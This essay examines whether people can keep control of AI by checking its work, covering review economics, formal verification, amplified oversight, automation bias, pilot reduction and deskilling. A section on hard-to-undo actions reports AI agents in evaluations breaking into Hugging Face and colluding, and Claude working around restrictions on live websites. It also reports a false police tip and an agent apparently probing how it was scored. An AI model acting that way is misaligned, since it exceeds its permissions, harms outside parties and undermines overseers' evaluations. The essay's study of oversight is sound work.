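A person who can't improve on a machine's answer may still be able to tell whether it is right. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works. A common argument is that people will keep control of AI by checking the designs, diagnoses and contracts it produces, which should take less time and skill than producing them.

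People can check an AI system's work well when they can get evidence that doesn't depend on how the system reached its answer. An engineer who doubts its design for a foundation pile can have a contractor build one, load it to one and a half times the weight it will carry, and measure how far it sinks. She doesn't have to follow the calculations. Tests do a similar job for software. In mathematics, a written proof provides this evidence because a reader can check whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

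Checking is much harder without such evidence. Comparing the design of Rustell's retaining wall with the file would not have revealed the water, because the file left it out. Length is another obstacle. At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than 25 years of full-time work to read the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some faults, such as a drain slowly filling with silt, take decades to appear, so a reviewer may retire without learning which of her approvals were mistakes.

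Checking work can even take more effort than producing it. The seL4 team wrote the core of an operating system in about two person-years and needed about 20 to prove it correct. A computer could then check the proof. So checking tends to be easy when the work comes with evidence that is easy to check. AI could make checking easier, because it can produce the evidence as well as the work.

### What a review is worth

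Most designs come without a proof of correctness, so somebody has to read them. Suppose a firm's engineers produce 100 designs a year, 5% of which contain a serious error, and a reviewer spots 80% of the errors, which is four a year. The firm then adopts an AI system that makes serious errors in only 0.5% of designs, and the firm takes on 2,000 designs a year. The remaining errors are harder to see, and the reviewer's attention slips because she finds them so rarely, so she spots only 40% of them. She now has to read twenty times as many designs to catch the same four errors.

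| | People design | AI designs, all reviewed | AI designs, riskiest 200 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Designs with a serious error | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Reviews | 100 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Errors in the reviewed designs | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Share that the reviewer spots | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Errors missed | 1 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Correct designs spoiled, at 1% of those reviewed | 1 | 20 | 2 |

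The last row accounts for correct designs that the reviewer changes and makes wrong. If a spoiled design does as much harm as a missed error, her review used to prevent a net three errors a year and now adds 16. For her review to do more good than harm in the second column, she would have to spoil fewer than about one correct design in 500, compared with one in 24 before. Needless changes often only waste money, for example by making a wall thicker than it has to be. If a spoiled design does a tenth as much harm as a missed error, the limit rises to one in 50.

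Each review is now worth a twentieth of what it was, since it takes 500 reviews to catch an error instead of 25. People also determine a smaller share of the results, because review corrects 0.2% of designs, down from 4%. But the firm uses twenty times as much human judgement in total, and a better method of review is more valuable because six errors now get through each year instead of one. Raising the detection rate by 10 percentage points would once have caught an extra error every two years, and now it would catch one every year.

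The third column shows one such method. Software picks out the 200 riskiest designs, which contain eight of the ten errors, and the reviewer has time to study them properly. The Swedish breast-screening trial used a similar approach, in which a second radiologist read only the riskiest scans. But the firm has to trust the software's ranking, and two of the errors are in designs that nobody reads.

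### Code and bug reports waiting for a reader

Software companies already face a version of this problem. Faros AI, which sells tools that measure software teams' work, reported in 2025 that developers on teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes. Those teams' reviews took 91% longer, and they had 9% more bugs per developer. The teams may have differed in other ways, and the coding tools of that period are now old, but the pattern fits Chen and Stratton's finding that code review is a bottleneck.

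Organisations differ on whether people should review AI-written code. The Linux kernel project's guidance on AI coding assistants makes the person who submits a change responsible for reviewing all the AI-written code in it. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described how the AI team at StrongDM, a security company, forbids people to write or review code. Instead, the team tests its software against written scenarios of how customers will use it, which it hides from the coding agents. People at StrongDM still judge what the software should do, but they do so when writing the scenarios. If a customer has a need that nobody thought of, neither the code nor the scenarios will cover it.

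There are also too few reviewers to check the flaws AI reports in code that people wrote. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects for security flaws and reported 23,019 candidates. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them by 22 May and confirmed 1,726, or 91%. The firms probably didn't receive a random sample, so the rest may be less reliable. But even if the model was right half as often about the other 21,119, more than 9,000 real flaws had not been reviewed. The projects' maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 reports, and only 97 fixes had reached the projects' code.

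The model was much worse at judging how serious a flaw was. It gave the wrong severity rating to 14 of 27 published flaws with official identification numbers, and 13 of those ratings were too high. Only one of the eight flaws it rated "critical" kept that rating. The maintainers rated one of the others as low because an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal password. Help Net Security attributes such mistakes to facts about how people install and protect the software, which are hard to learn from the code. A security team that prioritized flaws by the model's ratings would have spent its scarce time on the wrong ones.

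### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal verification can replace some of this reading. It means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which states what the program is supposed to achieve. A proof can cover every possible input, which testing can't do for most programs. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years.

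Until recently, verification took so much expert labour that it was impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The work began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes.

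EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how Anthropic turned 239 tests into proofs in a few weeks. Anthropic restated each test as a mathematical claim that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote a proof of each claim for the compiled program, and repaired bugs it found along the way. The kernel of Rocq, a small piece of software that applies the rules of logic, then checked the proofs.

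This works without anyone having to trust Claude or read its proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs could replace human review of AI-written code, because the checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks. Mathematicians accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for the same reason. The checker could have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in every version. Verification has also become fast. In a June presentation from Lean (2026), Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptography library SymCrypt, says that "we are verifying code faster than we can write it".

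However, Anthropic and Theorem's proofs cover a narrow property. An image library that turned every photograph upside down would satisfy it, as long as the program didn't crash and the tests didn't check the picture's orientation. The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system, and they assume that programs do one thing at a time. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that somebody has proved. He adds that some parts of a program have no precise standard of correctness, just as an engineer can specify what a car's engine must do but has no formula for a good seat.

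### Whether the specification is right

The compression program lean-zip had bugs despite having a proof. Its main theorem, which kirancodes.me reproduces, is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns it unchanged. A Claude agent then ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual inputs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One could make the program stop working, and jmason.ie (2026) quotes an explanation that attributes it to a missing specification. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can supply any file. The other bug was in supporting software that the proofs assumed to be correct.

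Even a good specification of every component can leave out the route an attacker takes. In April 2026, attackers took $292 million from the cryptocurrency service KelpDAO. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, analysed the loss and found that every audited component on the blockchain had performed as specified. The attackers had got in through the systems around those components.

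In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) describe Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal, in which AI agents proved the app's core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that about 6.5 million lines of proof rest on some 26,000 lines of specification and machine description. People still have to judge whether those 26,000 lines are right, because if they are wrong, the proof may be valid but irrelevant. That is far less to check than the whole proof, about one line in every 250, but it would still fill a book of about 500 pages.

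People and agents drafted the specifications together, and people validated them. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. To test their approach, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code and confirmed that the altered versions violated the properties. Engineers could test an automatic design checker in the same way, by submitting a wall design with blocked drains and seeing whether the checker rejects it.

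Mathematicians have less trouble with specifications because they already agree on what the famous theorems state. Anthropic reports that when Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. For a new result, a person still has to check the statement. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that experts had to confirm that the code stated the problem correctly. Engineers have no such library to check against when they specify what a client needs from a retaining wall.

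Engineering software can also check the wrong structure. In Luo and colleagues' design system, the language model can confuse the length of one span with the length of the whole beam, so the system draws the structure and asks the user to confirm it before the analysis. Suppose a client wants a beam with two 6-metre spans, but the model takes 6 metres as the total length and designs a beam with two 3-metre spans. If the contractor uses the same section over the real spans, with the same load per metre, the bending forces will be four times as large as calculated and the beam will sag sixteen times as far. The design would still pass the software's checks, because the calculations are correct for the shorter beam. Anyone who knows the site can catch the mistake in seconds by looking at the drawing.

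A clear specification also makes errors easier to find. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was meant to follow. It found 11 when it reviewed only the code and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule. With a second method, in which the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct, telling it the rule raised the number from 8 to 21. The hint probably helped more than a full specification would, because it directed the model to the one rule the code broke, which an engineer writing a specification doesn't know in advance.

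AI systems are also getting better at working out the rules for themselves. Given only the code, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found 5 and the recent Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models recognised some of the bugs from their training, which exaggerates the improvement. On nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

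Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions becomes the bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but the examples support it. In the economists' terms, deciding what to prove has become a complement to writing proofs. Category Labs, a blockchain company, found a flaw in a planned feature before it had a program to verify. Its engineers wrote a mathematical model of the feature from a document describing it, and found the flaw within a few weeks by trying to prove that the design worked.

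Even a sound specification may not match the program that people run. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a developer of software-testing tools, distinguishes the specification from the program and the program from its effects in the world. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype for proving which language model produced a particular reply, could have a similar mismatch between its research paper, its formal description in Lean and its working code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that the three agree, and that someone has to check the Lean statements by hand to find out.

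### AI that helps people check AI

Where no proof is possible, an AI system can still help a person check another system's work, which researchers call amplified oversight. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for users. People and an AI fact-checker each judged whether a sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their answers with those of high-quality human raters.

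| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. For the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the researchers used the people's majority answer instead. The AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences and the people about 71.3%, so the switch added roughly 30 correct answers. People improved on a machine that was more accurate than they were overall, because their answers replaced its answers only where its confidence was low. This works only if the machine's confidence is low where it is likely to be wrong. It would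 presumably have been just as confident about Rustell's wall, where the records agreed with one another but were wrong.

Jain and colleagues also compared ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When the AI showed its verdict and its confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. An engineer might likewise learn more from an AI reviewer that shows her the relevant borehole logs than from one that tells her the ground is safe. But as people became better at the task, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. The participants were recruited online and not selected for skill at checking facts, so experts might stop benefiting from the help sooner.

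In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis, that firms could do much more checking if machines make it very cheap. Jev is a model that TypeSafe AI designed to make quick, inexpensive decisions for other software. Its name refers to William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who observed that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount burned. More machine checking could also mean more work for human judgement. Suppose a firm checks 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly transactions and refers 2% of those to a person. If it starts checking all 10,000 and still refers 2%, people will have 200 cases to deal with instead of 20.

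More checks don't always provide much more evidence, though. Hill cites a study in which nine leading AI models acting as judges gave about as much information as two independent votes. Suppose each AI reviewer misses one fault in five. Nine independent reviewers would all miss the same fault about once in two million faults, while two would both miss it once in 25. A firm that treated its nine similar reviewers as independent would be far too confident in designs that all nine had approved.

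Hill also separates evaluation from judgement and authorisation. A machine can evaluate whether a wall meets ten criteria, but someone has to judge whether those are the right criteria and decide whether the evidence is good enough to start building. The distinction doesn't prove that a machine couldn't do those things too, but it is useful for spotting where people may give up a decision without noticing. For example, whoever sets a firm's threshold for human review decides which cases people will see. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the 62% threshold sent 15% of the sentences to people and left the other 85% to the machine.

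### Actions that are hard to undo

A reviewer can reject a bad design before anyone builds it, but an AI agent may act before anyone checks what it is about to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

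These incidents support the argument that oversight matters more as agents become more capable. An agent that can do several days of skilled work without help can also do more damage before anyone notices, so review has to be prompt as well as accurate. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes a case from July in which Claude sent false information about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. By then, an accurate review could explain what had happened but was too late to stop the tip from reaching the police.

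People have more influence over agents when they set limits beforehand, such as which systems an agent can reach and what it must not do without permission. Engineers already protect machinery this way. A crane's load limiter stops a dangerous lift without waiting for the operator to notice it. The incidents don't show that a person should approve every action. If 700 agents each took one action a minute, someone would have to judge about 12 actions a second. A few human decisions about limits therefore become very valuable, while people see a shrinking fraction of what the agents do.

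Other AI systems can watch the agents continuously, but the agents may learn what those systems look for. METR concluded that the July attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. An agent that knows this could pass the check without doing the task well. That is a good reason to keep some tests out of its reach, as StrongDM does with its scenarios.

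## Why attention falls as the machine improves

A reviewer with good evidence and plenty of time can still miss an error because the machine has been right for so long that she has stopped expecting one. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits more than forty years ago. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person does, and then ask a person to watch the machine in case it fails.

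Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are badly suited to monitoring automated systems. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

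Good automation can also hide the early signs of a failure. Suppose a pipe starts to leak and the controller opens a valve further to keep the pressure steady. The gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open. Then the pressure collapses, leaving the operator little time to act. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. AI systems that produce designs often don't, since a wall designed for the wrong groundwater conditions can look just like a good one.

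### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Boredom explains only part of the fall in attention. Suppose a reviewer judges how suspicious each design looks. Sound designs average 0 on her scale and flawed ones average 2, but both groups have a standard deviation of 1, so their scores overlap. She reopens every design that scores above some threshold.

If missing an error costs 20 times as much as reopening a sound design, and a share p of designs contain an error, she should reopen a design when its score is at least this many times as likely to come from a flawed design as from a sound one:

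(1 − p) / 20p

The ratio is about 1 when 5% of designs contain an error and about 100 when 0.05% do. The best threshold therefore rises as the machine improves.

| Designs with an error | Share of errors she catches | Errors missed per 10,000 designs | Sound designs reopened per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 76 | 1,570 |
| 0.5% | 44% | 28 | 157 |
| 0.05% | 10% | 5 | 5 |

The reviewer is equally perceptive and careful in every row. She catches a smaller share of the errors because, when errors are rare, nearly all the designs that look suspicious are sound. The better machine still makes the firm safer, since fewer errors get through. But her review, which used to catch more than 400 errors in 10,000 designs, now catches one error in about 20,000 designs.

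People seem to pay less attention when what they are looking for is rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. If flawed designs score 1 on average instead of 2, the reviewer in the middle row catches only 4% of them.

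She may also put in less effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a person who can either accept the machine's answer or check the case herself, which takes effort but always gives the right answer. If the effort of checking equals a tenth of the value of a correct decision, she checks only when the machine's answer has less than a 90% chance of being right. When every answer has an 85% chance of being right, she checks them all and makes no mistakes. When every answer has a 95% chance, she checks none and gets 5% of cases wrong, so the better machine leads to worse decisions. This result depends on the generous assumption that her own checks never fail.

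### Recruiters and radiologists

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from their scores in an international survey of adult skills. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one of three AI systems, told those with AI how accurate their system was, and paid a bonus of up to $20 for correct decisions. The table gives his estimates for the last 32 applications, after a practice period.

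| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Almost perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% system followed its advice more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% system. But recruiters with the 85% system took about as long as those without AI, so the weaker system seems to have made people work harder, rather than the stronger one making them slack. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Users of the weaker system did better on a ten-point scale that also accounted for confidence, but that result was only borderline significant.

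Popular accounts have exaggerated the finding. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI at all. Dell'Acqua's figures don't show that, but they do show that the 85% system would have done about 11 points better without the recruiters. An employer who read the study as a reason to buy worse AI would overlook the better option of using the 85% system alone.

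Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment on mammograms. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
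|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists often followed the wrong suggestions, which is strong evidence of automation bias. But the study doesn't show that attention fades as errors become rare, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real product.

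Both experiments used simple predictions or invented suggestions, so they are mainly of historical interest. Later results are mixed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a test in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as clear, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear with or without AI, though each figure comes from just 30 readings.

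In the kidney trial, which used the more recent GPT-5, doctors made more mistakes by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. But those doctors had not spent months receiving excellent advice from the system. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens after a year in which the machine is almost never wrong, the situation that worried Bainbridge.

### Whether fluent machines get too much trust

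It is reasonable to check a machine less because it is accurate, but not because it writes fluently. We judge colleagues partly by how they write and speak, and a muddled report often reflects muddled thinking. This clue is less useful with a language model, which can present a guess about groundwater as smoothly as a measurement.

Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, argue that fluent output can turn review into a formality, especially in fields adjacent to the reviewer's own. A structural engineer reading about soil, for example, may know the vocabulary but be unable to tell whether the conclusion is right. There is little direct evidence that fluency has this effect. Sánchez finds it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but found no clinical study that had tested this. Margondai and colleagues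 cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, but that confidence could have come from how the AI expressed itself or from how well it had performed.

To study how mistakes affect trust, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being a patient and watch a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. In some versions, the technician made two mistakes and corrected them with help from an AI system or a reference book. The mistakes lowered people's opinion of him, as a human adviser's mistakes had in an earlier study of academic advising. When Kim and colleagues combined the two studies, mistakes reduced trust in the human expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI.

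The human expert made all the mistakes, and the AI's corrections were always right, so people had no reason to trust the AI less. The result therefore doesn't show that people forgive AI for its failures. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect on trust in the expert was significantly larger than the effect on trust in the AI.

They also found that viewers rated the technician's expertise at an average of 4.6 when he used the reference book, 5.0 when he asked the AI for help, and 5.7 when the AI monitored him automatically, although he performed equally well in all three versions. This suggests that visible AI supervision can make a person seem more competent, but there was no such difference in the advising study, so the effect may depend on the setting.

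Testing whether a personable manner makes people trust an assistant too much would require a different experiment. Researchers could give two groups the same flawed answers, one group receiving them from a warm, confident assistant and the other as plain notes, and count the errors each group caught.

### Flying airliners with fewer pilots

European regulators recently had to decide how much a second pilot's attention matters when automation does most of the flying. Large airliners must have two pilots, and long flights often carry extra pilots so they can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. Pilots may already nap for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies, but the solo period studied for this proposal lasted up to two and a half hours, including time for the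 sleeping pilot to wake up.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. In one experiment, the pilots flying alone had a comfortable or lighter workload and reported feeling bored throughout. Eighty percent of the participating crews reported high levels of fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

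A second pilot also watches the first. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. If a member of the cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes instead, the average delay would be at least seven and a half minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect incapacity as reliably as a colleague. A pilot who has been sleeping may also need up to 35 minutes to become fully alert.

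One pilot in the experiments chose the wrong airport for an emergency diversion, and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they went through the decision together. But crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise. This is weak evidence that flying alone is safe, because few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

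Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that the proposal was dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so they couldn't judge how well the systems would work. The manufacturers had to show that one pilot would be as safe as two. If defenders of the second pilot had instead been required to show that one was less safe, the same evidence might have led to a different decision. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) notes that the related conclusion about flying with only one pilot on board was based on current cockpits, so new technology could change it.

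*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027. After the study, EASA turned to "smart cockpits" that would support two pilots. Manufacturers are already working on the missing technology, as Niles points out in *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. The *RCO Update* (2025) from ALPA, a North American pilots' union, warns that the pressure to reduce crews has not ended. The union's safety concern is reasonable, but its members also have jobs at stake. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA was moving towards AI requirements for particular areas of aviation.

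Later that month, the US regulator stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna business jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of comparable Cessnas also flown by one pilot. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much a second pilot would have lowered the accident rate. The regulator also found that many exemption holders had broken the conditions.

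### Keeping people attentive

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, a firm could make errors more common by planting some. In the earlier example, a firm's AI system produces 2,000 designs a year, ten of which contain a serious error. If the firm adds 95 designs with deliberate errors, the overall rate rises from 0.5% to 5%. A reviewer who lowers her threshold for reopening a design to match the new rate will catch about eight of the ten real errors instead of four, but she will also reopen about 330 sound designs instead of 30.

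If a missed error costs as much as 20 unnecessary investigations, the four extra catches are worth about 80 investigations, but the firm pays for about 300 to get them. Planting errors therefore makes things worse if the reviewer's threshold was already right, but it helps if she had stopped paying attention or become too lenient. It also lets the firm estimate what share of real errors she misses. If she finds 57 of the 95 planted errors, and these are as hard to spot as real ones, she is probably missing about 40% of the real ones.

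Bainbridge objected to artificially increasing a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A firm can partly avoid the loss of trust by telling the reviewer afterwards which errors it planted, so that she doesn't blame the machine for them. It must also ensure that nobody builds from a design containing a planted error.

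Another remedy is to make people form their own opinion before they see the machine's. The evidence that this works is weak. Doctors did no better by going first in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and doctors in the kidney trial gave worse first answers when they knew that suggestions were coming. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) examined how trainee radiologists revised their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. When the trainees changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so they may have been reassured without looking at the image again.

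A full first opinion also gives up most of the time that AI saves. At 40 hours a wall, designing 2,000 walls by hand would take 80,000 hours. If an engineer instead spent ten minutes per wall writing down where she expects water to collect before she opens the AI's design, it would take about 330 hours. It would also make her think about the error that matters most in this example.

Selective review has better evidence behind it, since radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial found more cancers with less reading. The calculation about rare errors suggests one reason this could work. If software picks out 200 designs that contain eight of the ten errors, the error rate among them is 4%, and a reviewer with the best threshold catches about 82% of those eight.

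People may also find selective review less tedious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses.

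Errors may collect where nobody looks. If two flawed designs remain among the other 1,800, a random sample of 100 has only an 11% chance of including either. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that some people correct individual outputs while others look for patterns over days or weeks. Someone looking for patterns might notice that walls on clay had become thinner since a software update, even though no single design looked wrong. Gaube and colleagues don't measure how well this works.

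Training seems to need more than a warning. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays even after being told the AI system was unreliable. A little practice may not be enough either. Dell'Acqua's recruiters practised on eight applications with AI and learned after each one whether they had been right, yet those with the 85% system still did much worse than the system alone.

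Airlines already train pilots in simulators, where instructors can stage failures that a pilot may never meet in service. Rutten and colleagues expected training for solo flying to add relatively little to existing costs. A design firm would have to create its own exercises from past failures and pay engineers to do them. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

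## How expertise is gained and lost

Long practice makes people better at some kinds of work, but at others it only makes them more confident. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists with opposite views of experts, spent several years working out what makes the difference. Klein had studied fire commanders who could tell that a building was about to collapse. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he knew how each would turn out, but learned from their results that his assessments were almost worthless.

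Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a pattern from memory. They think it deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect infections before blood tests did, sometimes from signs not yet described in the medical literature. Stock pickers have no such cues to learn, because prices already reflect whatever the public knows.

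Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. He had good reason to feel confident, which is why Kahneman and Klein consider confidence a poor guide to accuracy.

### What a graduate engineer learns from

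Rustell writes that graduates acquire judgement by checking calculations, reviewing drawings and writing specifications while experienced engineers explain the reasons. This work meets both conditions fairly well, because the same mechanics apply to beams on every job and a supervisor can mark up a drawing within a day.

Engineers learn much less from finished structures. Suppose a graduate designs a wall to resist 1.5 times the push she calculates. If she underestimates the push by 30%, the true push is 1.43 times her figure. The wall still stands, so she could repeat the mistake for years without finding out.

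Judging ground conditions is even harder to learn. If one site in fifty has hidden water, an engineer who has designed walls for 500 sites will have met about ten wet ones. If she orders extra boreholes only where she suspects water, she learns how often her suspicions are wrong, but not how many wet sites she took for dry. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts and poor at spotting fraud. An engineer may likewise be expert at reading drawings but only moderately good at judging ground.

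If AI does the routine calculations, a graduate makes fewer mistakes for her supervisor to correct, so she loses her best source of feedback. But if she does the calculations herself, AI could mark them within seconds. An experienced engineer has a different problem, because she may lose a skill she already has. People call both problems "deskilling", but researchers have to study them differently.

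### Doctors working without AI after using it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compares the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after.

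| | Before AI | After AI arrived, switched off | After AI arrived, switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share that found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused when it is off.

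Other results fit poorly with a loss of skill. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and the fall in the total number of adenomas per examination was not statistically significant. They also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors looked.

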